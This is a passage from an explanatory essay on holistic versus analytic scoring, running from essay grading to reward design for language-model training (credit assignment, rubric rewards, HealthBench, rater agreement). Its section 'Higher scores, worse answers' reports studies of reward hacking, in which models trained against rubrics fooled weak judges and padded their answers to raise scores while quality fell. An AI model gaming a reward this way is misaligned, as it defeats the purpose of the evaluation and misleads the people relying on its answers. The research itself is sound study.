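|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 writers, stronger in content | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 9 writers, stronger in language | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

A teacher who saw only the last column might give both groups the same advice. But the percentages are only a rough guide, because the team chose more than half of the essays to cover the full range of scores. Each trait score was also the average of only two ratings, so some of the odd profiles may be rater error. Separate scores would have added less for the other 87% to 89% of examinees, whose trait scores tended to rise and fall together.

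Liz Hamp-Lyons, a specialist in second-language writing assessment, has argued hardest for separate scores. Edward White, a leading defender of holistic scoring, had called analytic scoring reductionist. According to Carr, Hamp-Lyons replied in 1991 that holistic scoring is the reductionist method, because it turns a complex response into a single score. Carr also reports her view that with holistic scoring "diagnostic feedback is out of the question". Both critics have a point, since a holistic score discards the profile of separate traits and a sum of trait scores discards the way the traits interact. Hamp-Lyons returned to the subject in the journal *Assessing Writing* with an editorial, *Farewell to holistic scoring?* (Hamp-Lyons, 2016), and a sequel, *Farewell to holistic scoring. Part two: Why build a house with only one brick?* (Hamp-Lyons, 2016).

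White's more difficult objection was that nobody agrees on what the separable skills of writing are. Carr answers that raters do seem able to judge command of English separately from writing skill, as Cumming found in 1990. That would justify two scales for second-language writers, but Carr leaves open whether it would justify more.

### Knowing what to change

Scores on several traits can show a student which areas need work, but not how to improve them. The evidence that feedback improves writing comes from research on comments. Fathman and Whalley found in 1990 that students who received general comments on content and specific comments on grammar could improve significantly in both when they revised. Delandshere and Petrosky argued in 1998 that numerical ratings of any kind are too generic to explain an individual performance, and they wanted "substantive statements" instead. Their argument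 favors marking passages and writing notes on them over both trait scores and holistic scores.

Marking where a fault occurs matters more for a training algorithm than for a student. A student who receives just a 4 out of 6 can reread the essay and guess what went wrong, but the algorithm has only the numbers its designers provide.

### One false sentence in twelve

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the Suez Canal in twelve sentences of 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The seventh sentence gives the canal's opening year as 1896 instead of 1869, and the other eleven sentences are true.

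When a rater prefers one answer to another, that choice does not show which part of the answer led to it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which assigns the reward model's single score to the last token. In a 240-token answer, the other 239 tokens receive a reward of 0. The training algorithm then calculates each token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable in that context and those with a negative advantage less probable.

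One way to calculate advantages is to sample several answers to the same prompt and standardise their scores. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which apart from a tiny constant is

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the answer's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, then μ is 0.6 and σ is about 0.22. Say the Suez answer is the one with 0.9, because it is otherwise clear and complete. Its advantage is 1.34, and every token in it gets that value, including the tokens of "1896". Training therefore makes the wrong date more likely. Had the answer scored 0.3 because of the date, all 240 tokens would have received −1.34, and training would have discouraged eleven true sentences along with the false one.

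Sentence-level scoring gives +1 to the last token of each true sentence and −1 to the last token of the false one. If 90% of the model's sentences are true, the average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per sentence. Subtracting this average from each sentence's reward gives an advantage of +0.2 for a true sentence and −1.8 for the false one, which is then applied to every token in that sentence.

| Sentences | Reward from whole-response score | Advantage of each token | Reward from sentence scores | Advantage of each token |
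|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (true) | 0 | +1.34 | +1 on each sentence's last token | +0.2 |
| 7 (false) | 0 | +1.34 | −1 on its last token | −1.8 |
| 8–12 (true) | 0.9 on the answer's last token | +1.34 | +1 on each sentence's last token | +0.2 |

The two advantage columns are on different scales, so only the signs and the differences within a column matter.

This contrast is somewhat less sharp in real algorithms. Many also credit a sentence with the rewards that come after it, because an early sentence can lead to a later mistake. If later rewards count in full, the false sentence gets −0.8, the true sentence just before it gets −0.6, and the one after it gets +1.0. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues use, also trains a second network that uses the text so far to predict the remaining reward. If that prediction falls when "1896" appears, those tokens can receive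 a negative advantage even under a whole-response score. But the network then has to learn this from whole-response scores.

A misleading reward on one answer doesn't determine what the model eventually learns, either. If the model writes many answers about the canal, and those with the right date score higher on average, training will come to favour the right date. But the other sentences in each answer add noise to the score. If all twelve sentences affect the score equally and independently, the seventh accounts for only a twelfth of its variance, so the algorithm needs many answers to separate that sentence's effect from the rest. The credit-assignment argument is therefore mainly about how much data training needs.

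### How much a label can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and twelve true-or-false labels carry at most twelve.

Twelve true-or-false labels, one per sentence, usually carry fewer than twelve bits. If 90% of sentences are true, the label "true" is predictable, and each label carries 0.47 bits on average, or 5.6 bits for twelve independent labels. Correlation between the labels reduces the total further. An answer that confuses Suez with Panama may contain eight false sentences because of that one mistake. If the twelve sentences were always either all true or all false, their labels would carry at most one bit in total.

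Comparisons also give less than the maximum information because labelers make mistakes. A labeler who picks the consensus answer 84% of the time, the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's labelers, supplies only about 0.37 bits about what the consensus is. Mistakes reduce the information in sentence labels too. But labelers can also rank more than two responses. A ranking of nine, the longest in the InstructGPT project, can provide up to log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, though the labeler has to read all nine responses.

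These totals measure how much information the feedback contains, not how relevant it is. For example, twelve labels for truth don't cover tone, which may decide which of two answers a rater prefers.

### Finding the fault without human marks

Software can also divide a whole-response reward without anyone marking passages. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much a reward model's score would fall if a blank replaced a token, and treats that drop as the token's contribution. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the reward into shares for sentences and then for tokens. The shares are never negative, and the sign of the whole response's advantage determines whether training encourages or discourages its tokens. In the Suez answer with an advantage of +1.34, this method could reduce the encouragement for "1896" to almost nothing but could not turn it into a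 penalty.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) starts with the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. A method that gives every token the same advantage credits the wrong column as much as the rest of the query. The paper proposes having the model reread its response twice, once with the information that an automatic checker used and once without it. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two readings then receive most of that checker's reward or penalty.

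Such methods weaken the case for human marks where a reward model or checker can already detect the error. But none of them provides the information that 1896 is wrong, which a rater gives by highlighting the date.

### Faults with no location

The main objection to marking passages is that a text can be bad even if no single passage in it is. An answer about the Suez Canal could contain twelve true sentences and still omit the crisis of 1956, which the user had asked about. It might describe Egypt's nationalisation of the canal before its construction, or use formal legal language with a nine-year-old. A rater can't highlight the omission, could mark any of several passages for the poor order, and would have to highlight the entire text for the tone. Sentence labels alone could even make answers worse, because if each true sentence scores +1, a model can increase its reward by adding trivial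 ones.

The usual solution is to give faults such as missing information their own labels, which apply to the whole text. Wu and colleagues used a separate reward model to score the complete response for missing information. They assigned its score to the last token and combined it with the scores for individual passages in a weighted sum.

Separate scores for the whole response record the reason for a verdict but not the location of the fault, so a penalty for incompleteness has the same credit-assignment problem as any other whole-response score. For some faults, the missing location may not matter much. In Fathman and Whalley's study, students improved their content after general comments, while the comments on grammar were specific. If model outputs resemble essays in this respect, which is only an inference, marking the location is more useful for a wrong date than for a thin argument.

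The reply works less well for faults that nobody foresaw. For instance, an answer can mislead by which true facts it includes, and a rater comparing two whole answers can react to that without having a name for it. A rater filling in a form can record the fault only if the form lists it, and White's doubt about whether anyone can list the separable qualities of writing applies to that list too. A line for overall quality would cover faults missing from the list, but it would be a holistic score.

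## The case for combining whole and part judgements

Wiseman preferred impression marking for selecting pupils but saw the value of separate criteria for teaching them. Haswell and Elliot consider this one of the earliest distinctions between a scoring method and the use of its scores. Later examiners combined the two kinds of judgement in a single assessment, and some developers now train language models on a similar mixture.

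Teachers' preferences fit Wiseman's division. In *Alternative Approaches to Scoring*, Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998) had raters score six middle-school science tasks by two methods, one more holistic and the other more analytic. The raters overwhelmingly preferred the more analytic method for information on how to improve instruction. This is evidence of what raters find useful, but it doesn't show that pupils learned more.

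If the analogy with schools holds, a developer also has to both select and teach. Deciding which of two models to release resembles selection, and an overall preference may be enough for it, while improving a model is closer to teaching.

### Joined methods in essay scoring

Trait-informed scoring became common in the 1980s. Raters usually give one score while attending to a few chosen traits, such as support or logic. Sometimes they score each trait and add up the results, which is hard to distinguish from analytic scoring. Haswell and Elliot object to calling all these procedures "holistic" because the reasoning behind them is often incompatible.

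Primary-trait scoring limits the judgement to what the task requires. For a letter asking a head teacher to change a rule, the scoring guide might cover whether the pupil makes a clear request and supports it, but not spelling. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils can do, tried the method in 1973–74. Rexford Brown, who helped to develop it there, had grown sceptical of general impressions: "Holistic scorers need never explain what they are doing."

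NAEP did not give up holistic scoring, however. Its report on writing from 1974 to 1984 used both methods. A primary-trait score on five levels, from unrateable to elaborated, measured whether pupils had accomplished the task. A holistic score on a six-point scale measured overall fluency relative to the other papers, without a rubric. A pupil could therefore do well on one and badly on the other, and the report would record both. (When one rater gives both kinds of score, the order can matter, because the first may colour the second.)

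Part scores can also be used to check whole ones. In 1981, Edys Quellmalz, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed studies in which raters' standards drifted during a scoring session. She concluded that holistic scores and analytic totals both seemed to hide changes in how raters judged the components. She advised rating the components separately, at least while developing a scale.

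### Turning a checklist into a reward

The current counterpart in model training is the rubric-based reward. Each prompt has its own list of criteria. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether a response meets them, and the decisions are combined into one number. People contribute mainly beforehand, by writing the criteria or supplying reference answers that a model uses to write them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents rubrics as a middle ground between rigid automatic checks and opaque holistic evaluation.

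Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard weighted sum:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The team set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose an adult took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and asks whether to take two more. A cautious answer tells the user to wait until four hours after the last dose. A permissive answer tells the user to go ahead, take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and drink some water.

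| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Permissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to leave at least four hours between doses | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| States the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests water or rest | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting another medicine that contains paracetamol | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

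The permissive answer gets the main point wrong, but the two answers tie because adding up the scores lets the daily limit and the glass of water make up for the missing instruction to wait.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric, with its labels, and rates the response once from 1 to 10. This is close to trait-informed holistic scoring, and the judge could give the permissive answer a very low mark. Both methods give the whole response a single score, so neither solves the credit-assignment problem.

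### Weighted sum or overall judgement

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. During training, Qwen2.5-7B produced 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored them.

One overall rating made with the rubric in view gave better results than the weighted sum and the other methods tested. The team found the weighted sum easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Rating with the rubric improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, compared with rating without one. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than lists written for each prompt.

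In another experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Each reward in this table was a single overall rating.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
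| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric added 12 points, but a reference answer without a rubric added 7.8, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge expert knowledge, whatever its format. The HealthBench results may also overstate the benefit of rubrics, because HealthBench itself scores answers by rubric and, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the test responses. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

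### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a comparable Chinese benchmark, HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a response meets.

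*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. A response's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available. If 20 positive points are available, a response that earns 8 and 5 points but loses 6 for a fault scores 7/20, or 0.35. A single response can score below zero.

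OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether responses met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged criteria met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.36.

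Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases and chance. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, about the same as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

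Agreement can be much higher on other material. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians who judged 197 test items based on HealthBench reached a kappa of 0.897, after the researchers discarded five items with conflicting rubrics.

### Who sets the weights

The large set of physician judgements covers only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations, and records only whether a response met each one. Physicians who agree that an answer mentions a drug interaction may still disagree about whether that is worth three points or ten. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for having people write and weight its criteria without a transparent reason for putting one element above another. *GAPS* takes its own criteria from medical guidelines.

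Precise weights may matter less in training than this criticism implies. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important and so on, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9%. In that experiment, using a wide range of criteria helped more than labelling their importance.

A criterion's assigned weight, w, may also differ from its effective weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a graded score. They define a criterion's gain, Δ, as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that do not. Its effective weight is w × Δ. If two criteria have equal assigned weights but gains of 0.9 and 0.3, the first has three times as much influence.

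Correcting the scores by rescaling them so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings less accurate. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it reduced the share of response groups in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though the team used the true labels for the rescaling. This is partly because rescaling a criterion the judge can barely assess also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses.

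### Errors that no one listed

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how well rubrics catch mistakes the rubric writers had not anticipated. They took model answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, without reference to the rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The team then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric.

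Ties were the most common result. With a win for the original counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the average was 0.599 on HealthBench, where chance is 0.5. The average was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, with only about two criteria per question. The original scored higher on the rubrics in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Clinicians agreed unanimously that errors in doses and numerical thresholds mattered, but these were among the errors that the rubrics detected worst.

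These results give little support for adding a general criterion for correctness or overall quality as a remedy. HealthBench criteria written for the specific question separated the answers somewhat better (0.61) than general criteria (0.54). A general criterion helps only if the judge already knows that the dose is wrong.

Checking facts against outside sources was more promising when the team tried it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. The system picked out claims to check and searched for evidence on each one. It selected the inserted error in 88.7% of cases and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and the team could not tell how many of those claims were actually wrong.

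### Higher scores, worse answers

Experiments now support the earlier worry that a model trained against a rubric might learn to satisfy the rubric and little else. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from simple mistakes by the judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models.

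The weak judge was easy to fool. At regular intervals, the team checked the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to accept a response that met only half of a two-part criterion.

The second problem persisted with a stronger judge. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

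Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics is responsible. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench show a smaller imbalance in the same direction, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

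*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. It reports training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then testing it on HealthBench. The score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which cover such things as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

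Tests on the untrained model's answers showed why this works. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Length did not fully explain this, because making the answers 42% shorter did not change the consensus score. This is reason to doubt that length penalties are enough, although HealthBench Professional now has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses.

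Changing how the judgements were combined helped. When the same criteria were grouped, and a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it, the model recovered a third of the loss. When the judge gave the whole list one overall score, the model recovered nearly 40%. This agrees with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a single judgement made with the criteria in view did better than adding up scores for each criterion. More than half of the loss remained with either method, so the content of the rubrics may well matter too.

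Grouping again requires someone to decide which parts belong together, and that decision can change which answer scores higher. In the paracetamol example, suppose the four-hour wait and the warning about other medicines form one group, and the daily limit and the water form another. The cautious answer then keeps its score of 0.66, and the permissive one drops to 1.0/2.9, or 0.34. If the daily limit moves to the first group, the cautious answer fails that group and scores 0, while the permissive answer gets 0.10 for the water.

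Other proposals change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes its defects before training, *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and their weights in response to the model's errors, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so that the criteria vary between steps.

The damage also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different model families compared answers without seeing a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, the judges disagreed. In writing tasks, both preferred the model trained on a weighted sum of criteria in at least 98% of pairs.

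## Which kind of judgement do raters agree on more?

If two raters would score the same answer differently, its score depends partly on who read it. Precise criteria have mostly failed to reduce this problem with essays, although supporters of analytic scoring have often expected them to help. Essay raters agree about as well on one overall score as on a total of part scores, and better on either than on most of the individual parts. Fewer researchers have compared the two methods on model outputs, and their results depend heavily on how they measured agreement.

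### Comparisons on essays

Critics of the US Foreign Service's composition exam considered its marking unreliable. In *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, Coward (1950) compared the existing method, which she called "atomistic", with "holistic" grading. She asked which was more reliable and whether the two measured the same abilities.

Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading*, tested four readers of an American history essay question from the 1962 Advanced Placement exam. The readers used a holistic method, with one score per paper, and an analytical method, with three. Neither method was clearly more reliable, but with so few readers, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference in reliability. The readers' standards differed significantly from one reader to another and from day to day.

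A much larger German study, Schipolowski and Böhme's *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (2016), did find a difference. It used short texts, such as newspaper reports and letters to the editor, by 1,365 Grade 8 pupils. One group of seven raters judged the texts on a five-level scale for overall quality and on four-level scales for content, style and language correctness. A second group of seven checked each text against 14 yes-or-no criteria, including grammar, punctuation and text structure. For each of the seven writing tasks, two raters from the same group scored about 200 texts.

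The researchers measured agreement with kappa for the criteria and with the intraclass correlation for the scales. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between texts rather than between raters. The two statistics are comparable in size here, and the table gives the median across tasks.

| What raters judged | Possible scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
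| Overall quality | Five levels | 0.69 |
| Content | Four levels | 0.71 |
| Style | Four levels | 0.62 |
| Language correctness | Four levels | 0.66 |
| A single criterion | Yes or no | 0.46 |
| Sum of the 14 criteria | 0 to 14 | 0.73 |

Agreement on some criteria was far below the median. For vocabulary, it was so low on every task that the researchers dropped that criterion from their later analyses, and for grammar it was about 0.30 or below on several tasks. Raters who scored the same texts twice were also more consistent with themselves on the scales (0.84) than on the criteria (0.71).

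*Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) found that holistic and analytic scores were almost equally dependable. Ten raters marked 36 English essays by students at a Turkish university out of 10, first holistically and three weeks later analytically, with set weights for grammar, content, organisation, style and mechanics. Dependability, a form of reliability that counts differences in rater severity as error, was 0.43 for one rater's holistic score and 0.41 for one rater's analytic total. For the average of ten raters, it was 0.88 and 0.87. The holistic round came first, so practice may have made the analytic scores slightly more dependable.

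Han and Huang also describe a 2008 experiment by Barkaoui, in which 60 raters scored 24 essays. The raters agreed with one another more when they scored holistically, but individual raters were more self-consistent when they scored traits separately.

Raters also agreed slightly more on overall quality than on any single aspect in an unusually dense set of ratings. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) analysed 140 essays that the same 80 raters had scored for overall quality and for ten separate aspects. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters, was 0.297 for overall quality and between 0.172 and 0.278 for the aspects. Of the aspects, raters agreed most on accuracy and least on how involved the writer seemed.

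### Scale points, totals and training

Much of the gap in the German study may come from the number of points on the scales. Two raters with almost the same impression of a pupil's grammar will still disagree on a yes-or-no question if one impression falls just above the pass mark and the other just below. Suppose that two raters' impressions are normally distributed and correlate at r, and that each rater passes the better half of the texts. The kappa between their verdicts is then

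κ = (2/π) arcsin(r),

with the angle in radians. For r = 0.69, the figure for overall quality, this gives 0.48, which is close to the 0.46 for a single criterion. Cutting a scale down to two points could therefore produce nearly the whole gap, even if raters perceived grammar as consistently as overall quality. The four-level scales support this explanation, since each of them also covered only one quality and yet they reached 0.62 to 0.71.

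The number of scale points also affects which agreement statistic is appropriate. In the German study, two raters gave the same overall score to 57% of texts and the same answer on 83% of criteria. Percentage agreement is higher for the criteria only because raters are more likely to agree by chance on two options than on five.

Adding up the criterion scores restores most of the lost reliability, because a text that narrowly fails one criterion may narrowly pass another. If all 14 criteria measured the same quality and raters' errors on them were independent, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a reliability of 0.92 for the total. The actual figure is only 0.73, probably because the criteria measure partly different things and a rater who is harsh on one may be harsh on others. Han and Huang compared holistic scores with analytic totals, so their similar results for the two are poor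 evidence of how well raters agree on the separate scores, which are the main reason for scoring analytically.

Differences in training may matter more than either of these. Schipolowski and Böhme gave each rater about 80 hours of training per scoring system, and agreement on a single overall score reached 0.69. Han and Huang's raters had one 25-minute training session per method, and the comparable figure was 0.43. The studies differed in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole gap.

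Rater selection also has a large effect on agreement. Bannò and colleagues kept only the 12 of 80 raters whose scores fitted a statistical model acceptably on every aspect. Alpha for overall quality nearly doubled, to 0.579, and alpha for the individual aspects rose to between 0.409 and 0.542. Part of this gain is circular, because the team selected raters for consistency and then measured their consistency on the same essays. Among these raters, agreement was still highest for overall quality, but only by a small margin.

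If agreement on model outputs depends on the same things as agreement on essays, which is an inference, then the raters' training and the number of scale points would matter more than whether raters judge wholes or parts. A developer who wants more agreement should look at those two first.

### Language models as essay raters

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that language models agreed more closely with human raters on an essay's overall quality than on its traits. The study tested five open models on three collections of essays and measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on the collection with overall scores, but only 0.32 and 0.41 on the two collections with trait scores.

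The collections have different writers, raters and scales, so we can't tell how much of this gap is due to the format, and the models are much weaker than today's best. The format did affect which instructions worked. A full description of each score level improved the model's overall scores, while a list of only the trait names usually worked better for scoring separate traits.

Severity explains much of the low agreement on some traits. Quadratic weighted kappa can be written as

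κ = 2c / (s₁² + s₂² + d²),

where c is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. A steady offset makes d larger and kappa smaller, even if both raters put the essays in the same order. On grammar, Llama's scores were on average 1.04 points below the human scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and kappa was 0.20. Without the offset, it would have been roughly 0.49.

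Removing the offset would hardly improve agreement on essay content in another collection. The model was only 0.18 points more lenient than the human raters, but kappa was still just 0.39 because the model and the raters disagreed about which essays had better content.

### Whole summaries and single clauses

Two studies from 2023 compared the formats on outputs from models that are now long out of date. The first, *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), found more agreement on small parts than on the whole. It used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by models and some by people. Three annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source. Three annotators also judged each clause-sized unit as faithful or not, and the study averaged these judgements. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged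 14.0 for the whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for the averaged unit judgements.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many yes-or-no answers narrows the spread whether or not the annotators agree. If they tossed a coin for each of 25 units, their averages would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, or 10 points, which is less than 14.0. A side experiment provides better evidence. Annotators checked 100 units, half of which contained planted errors such as a wrong name or an added negation, and kappa was between 0.63 and 0.71. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

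The two methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. Judging a random half of the units gave scores close to those from the full set (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but increased the spread between annotators by 30–40%.

Faithfulness also suits unit-by-unit checking, because a false statement appears at a specific place in the text. Krishna and colleagues did not test coherence or coverage of the most important points, and they warn that their findings may not apply to such qualities.

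More comparisons of this kind would be possible if researchers described their human evaluations better. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 33 papers on long summaries used several annotators per summary, but only 12 papers reported how much annotators agreed. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that many still left out important details, including what the raters were measuring.

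### Ratings that contradict choices

The other study from 2023, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover), compared absolute and comparative holistic judgements. People rated responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same responses or called them equal. The ratings and the choices led to the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

Most of the mismatches involved ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners. Some of these mismatches would have happened even with the same format, because raters disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1%. The comparison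 is rough, but it suggests that changing the format caused little more disagreement than changing the rater.

The format people used to judge responses still affected which training data looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small model. They measured the win rate, or how often the picks beat a reference model's answers. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who collects and evaluates preferences in the same format may therefore overestimate how well that format works.

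### Measuring agreement on marked passages

Agreement on span-level feedback is harder to define, because raters choose both where to mark and what to object to. Suppose an answer about the Suez Canal contains the sentence "The canal opened in 1896 after ten years of work." The year should be 1869. Rater A highlights "1896" and rater B highlights "opened in 1896". Rater C highlights "ten years", mistakenly believing that the work took longer. All three tick "factually wrong" as the reason.

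Researchers could compare these marks in several ways:

- **Exact match** requires two highlights to begin and end at the same words.
- **Token overlap** gives partial credit. A common version, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the two highlights. For A and B this is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.
- **Agreement on category** requires the same reason, usually for highlights in the same sentence, and ignores the exact words.

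| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token overlap (F1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same sentence and category | 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same complaint, but A and C do not. Exact match counts both pairs as disagreeing, and the category measure counts both as agreeing. Overlap separates the pairs in this example, but it depends on how long the highlights are. If a fourth rater objected to the year by marking the whole ten-word sentence, the overlap with A would be only 2 / 11, or 0.18.

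Another option is to count every word as a yes-or-no judgement. In a 240-word answer, A and B would agree on 238 words, or 99%, because both left nearly everything unmarked. Kappa corrects for this and comes to 0.50. Kappa gets closer to F1 as the amount of unmarked text grows, so the two are almost the same in long answers.

### What an unmarked passage means

CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement on 100 items that all their annotators had judged. Kappa was 0.47 for which of two responses was better, close to the figure of about 0.45 calculated earlier for InstructGPT's labelers. Agreement was negligible on which exact passages to mark and why.

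Exact match was a strict test for these data. Highlights averaged about 80 words, so two annotators could object to the same paragraph but start or end their highlights at different sentences. Annotators also ticked nearly four reasons per highlight on average, so their lists could differ in many ways.

CH-Wang and colleagues reply that low agreement does not mean the annotators actively disagreed. Nobody asked them to mark every good or bad passage, so they may have left out marks they would have endorsed if shown them. The team therefore treats the variation as information about the range of human preferences rather than as noise.

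Two annotators can agree completely about a response's faults and still mark different ones. Suppose a response has ten faults that every annotator would acknowledge, and each annotator marks five of them at random. Two annotators will then share 2.5 marks on average, so half of each annotator's marks will have no counterpart, even if both put the boundaries in the same places.

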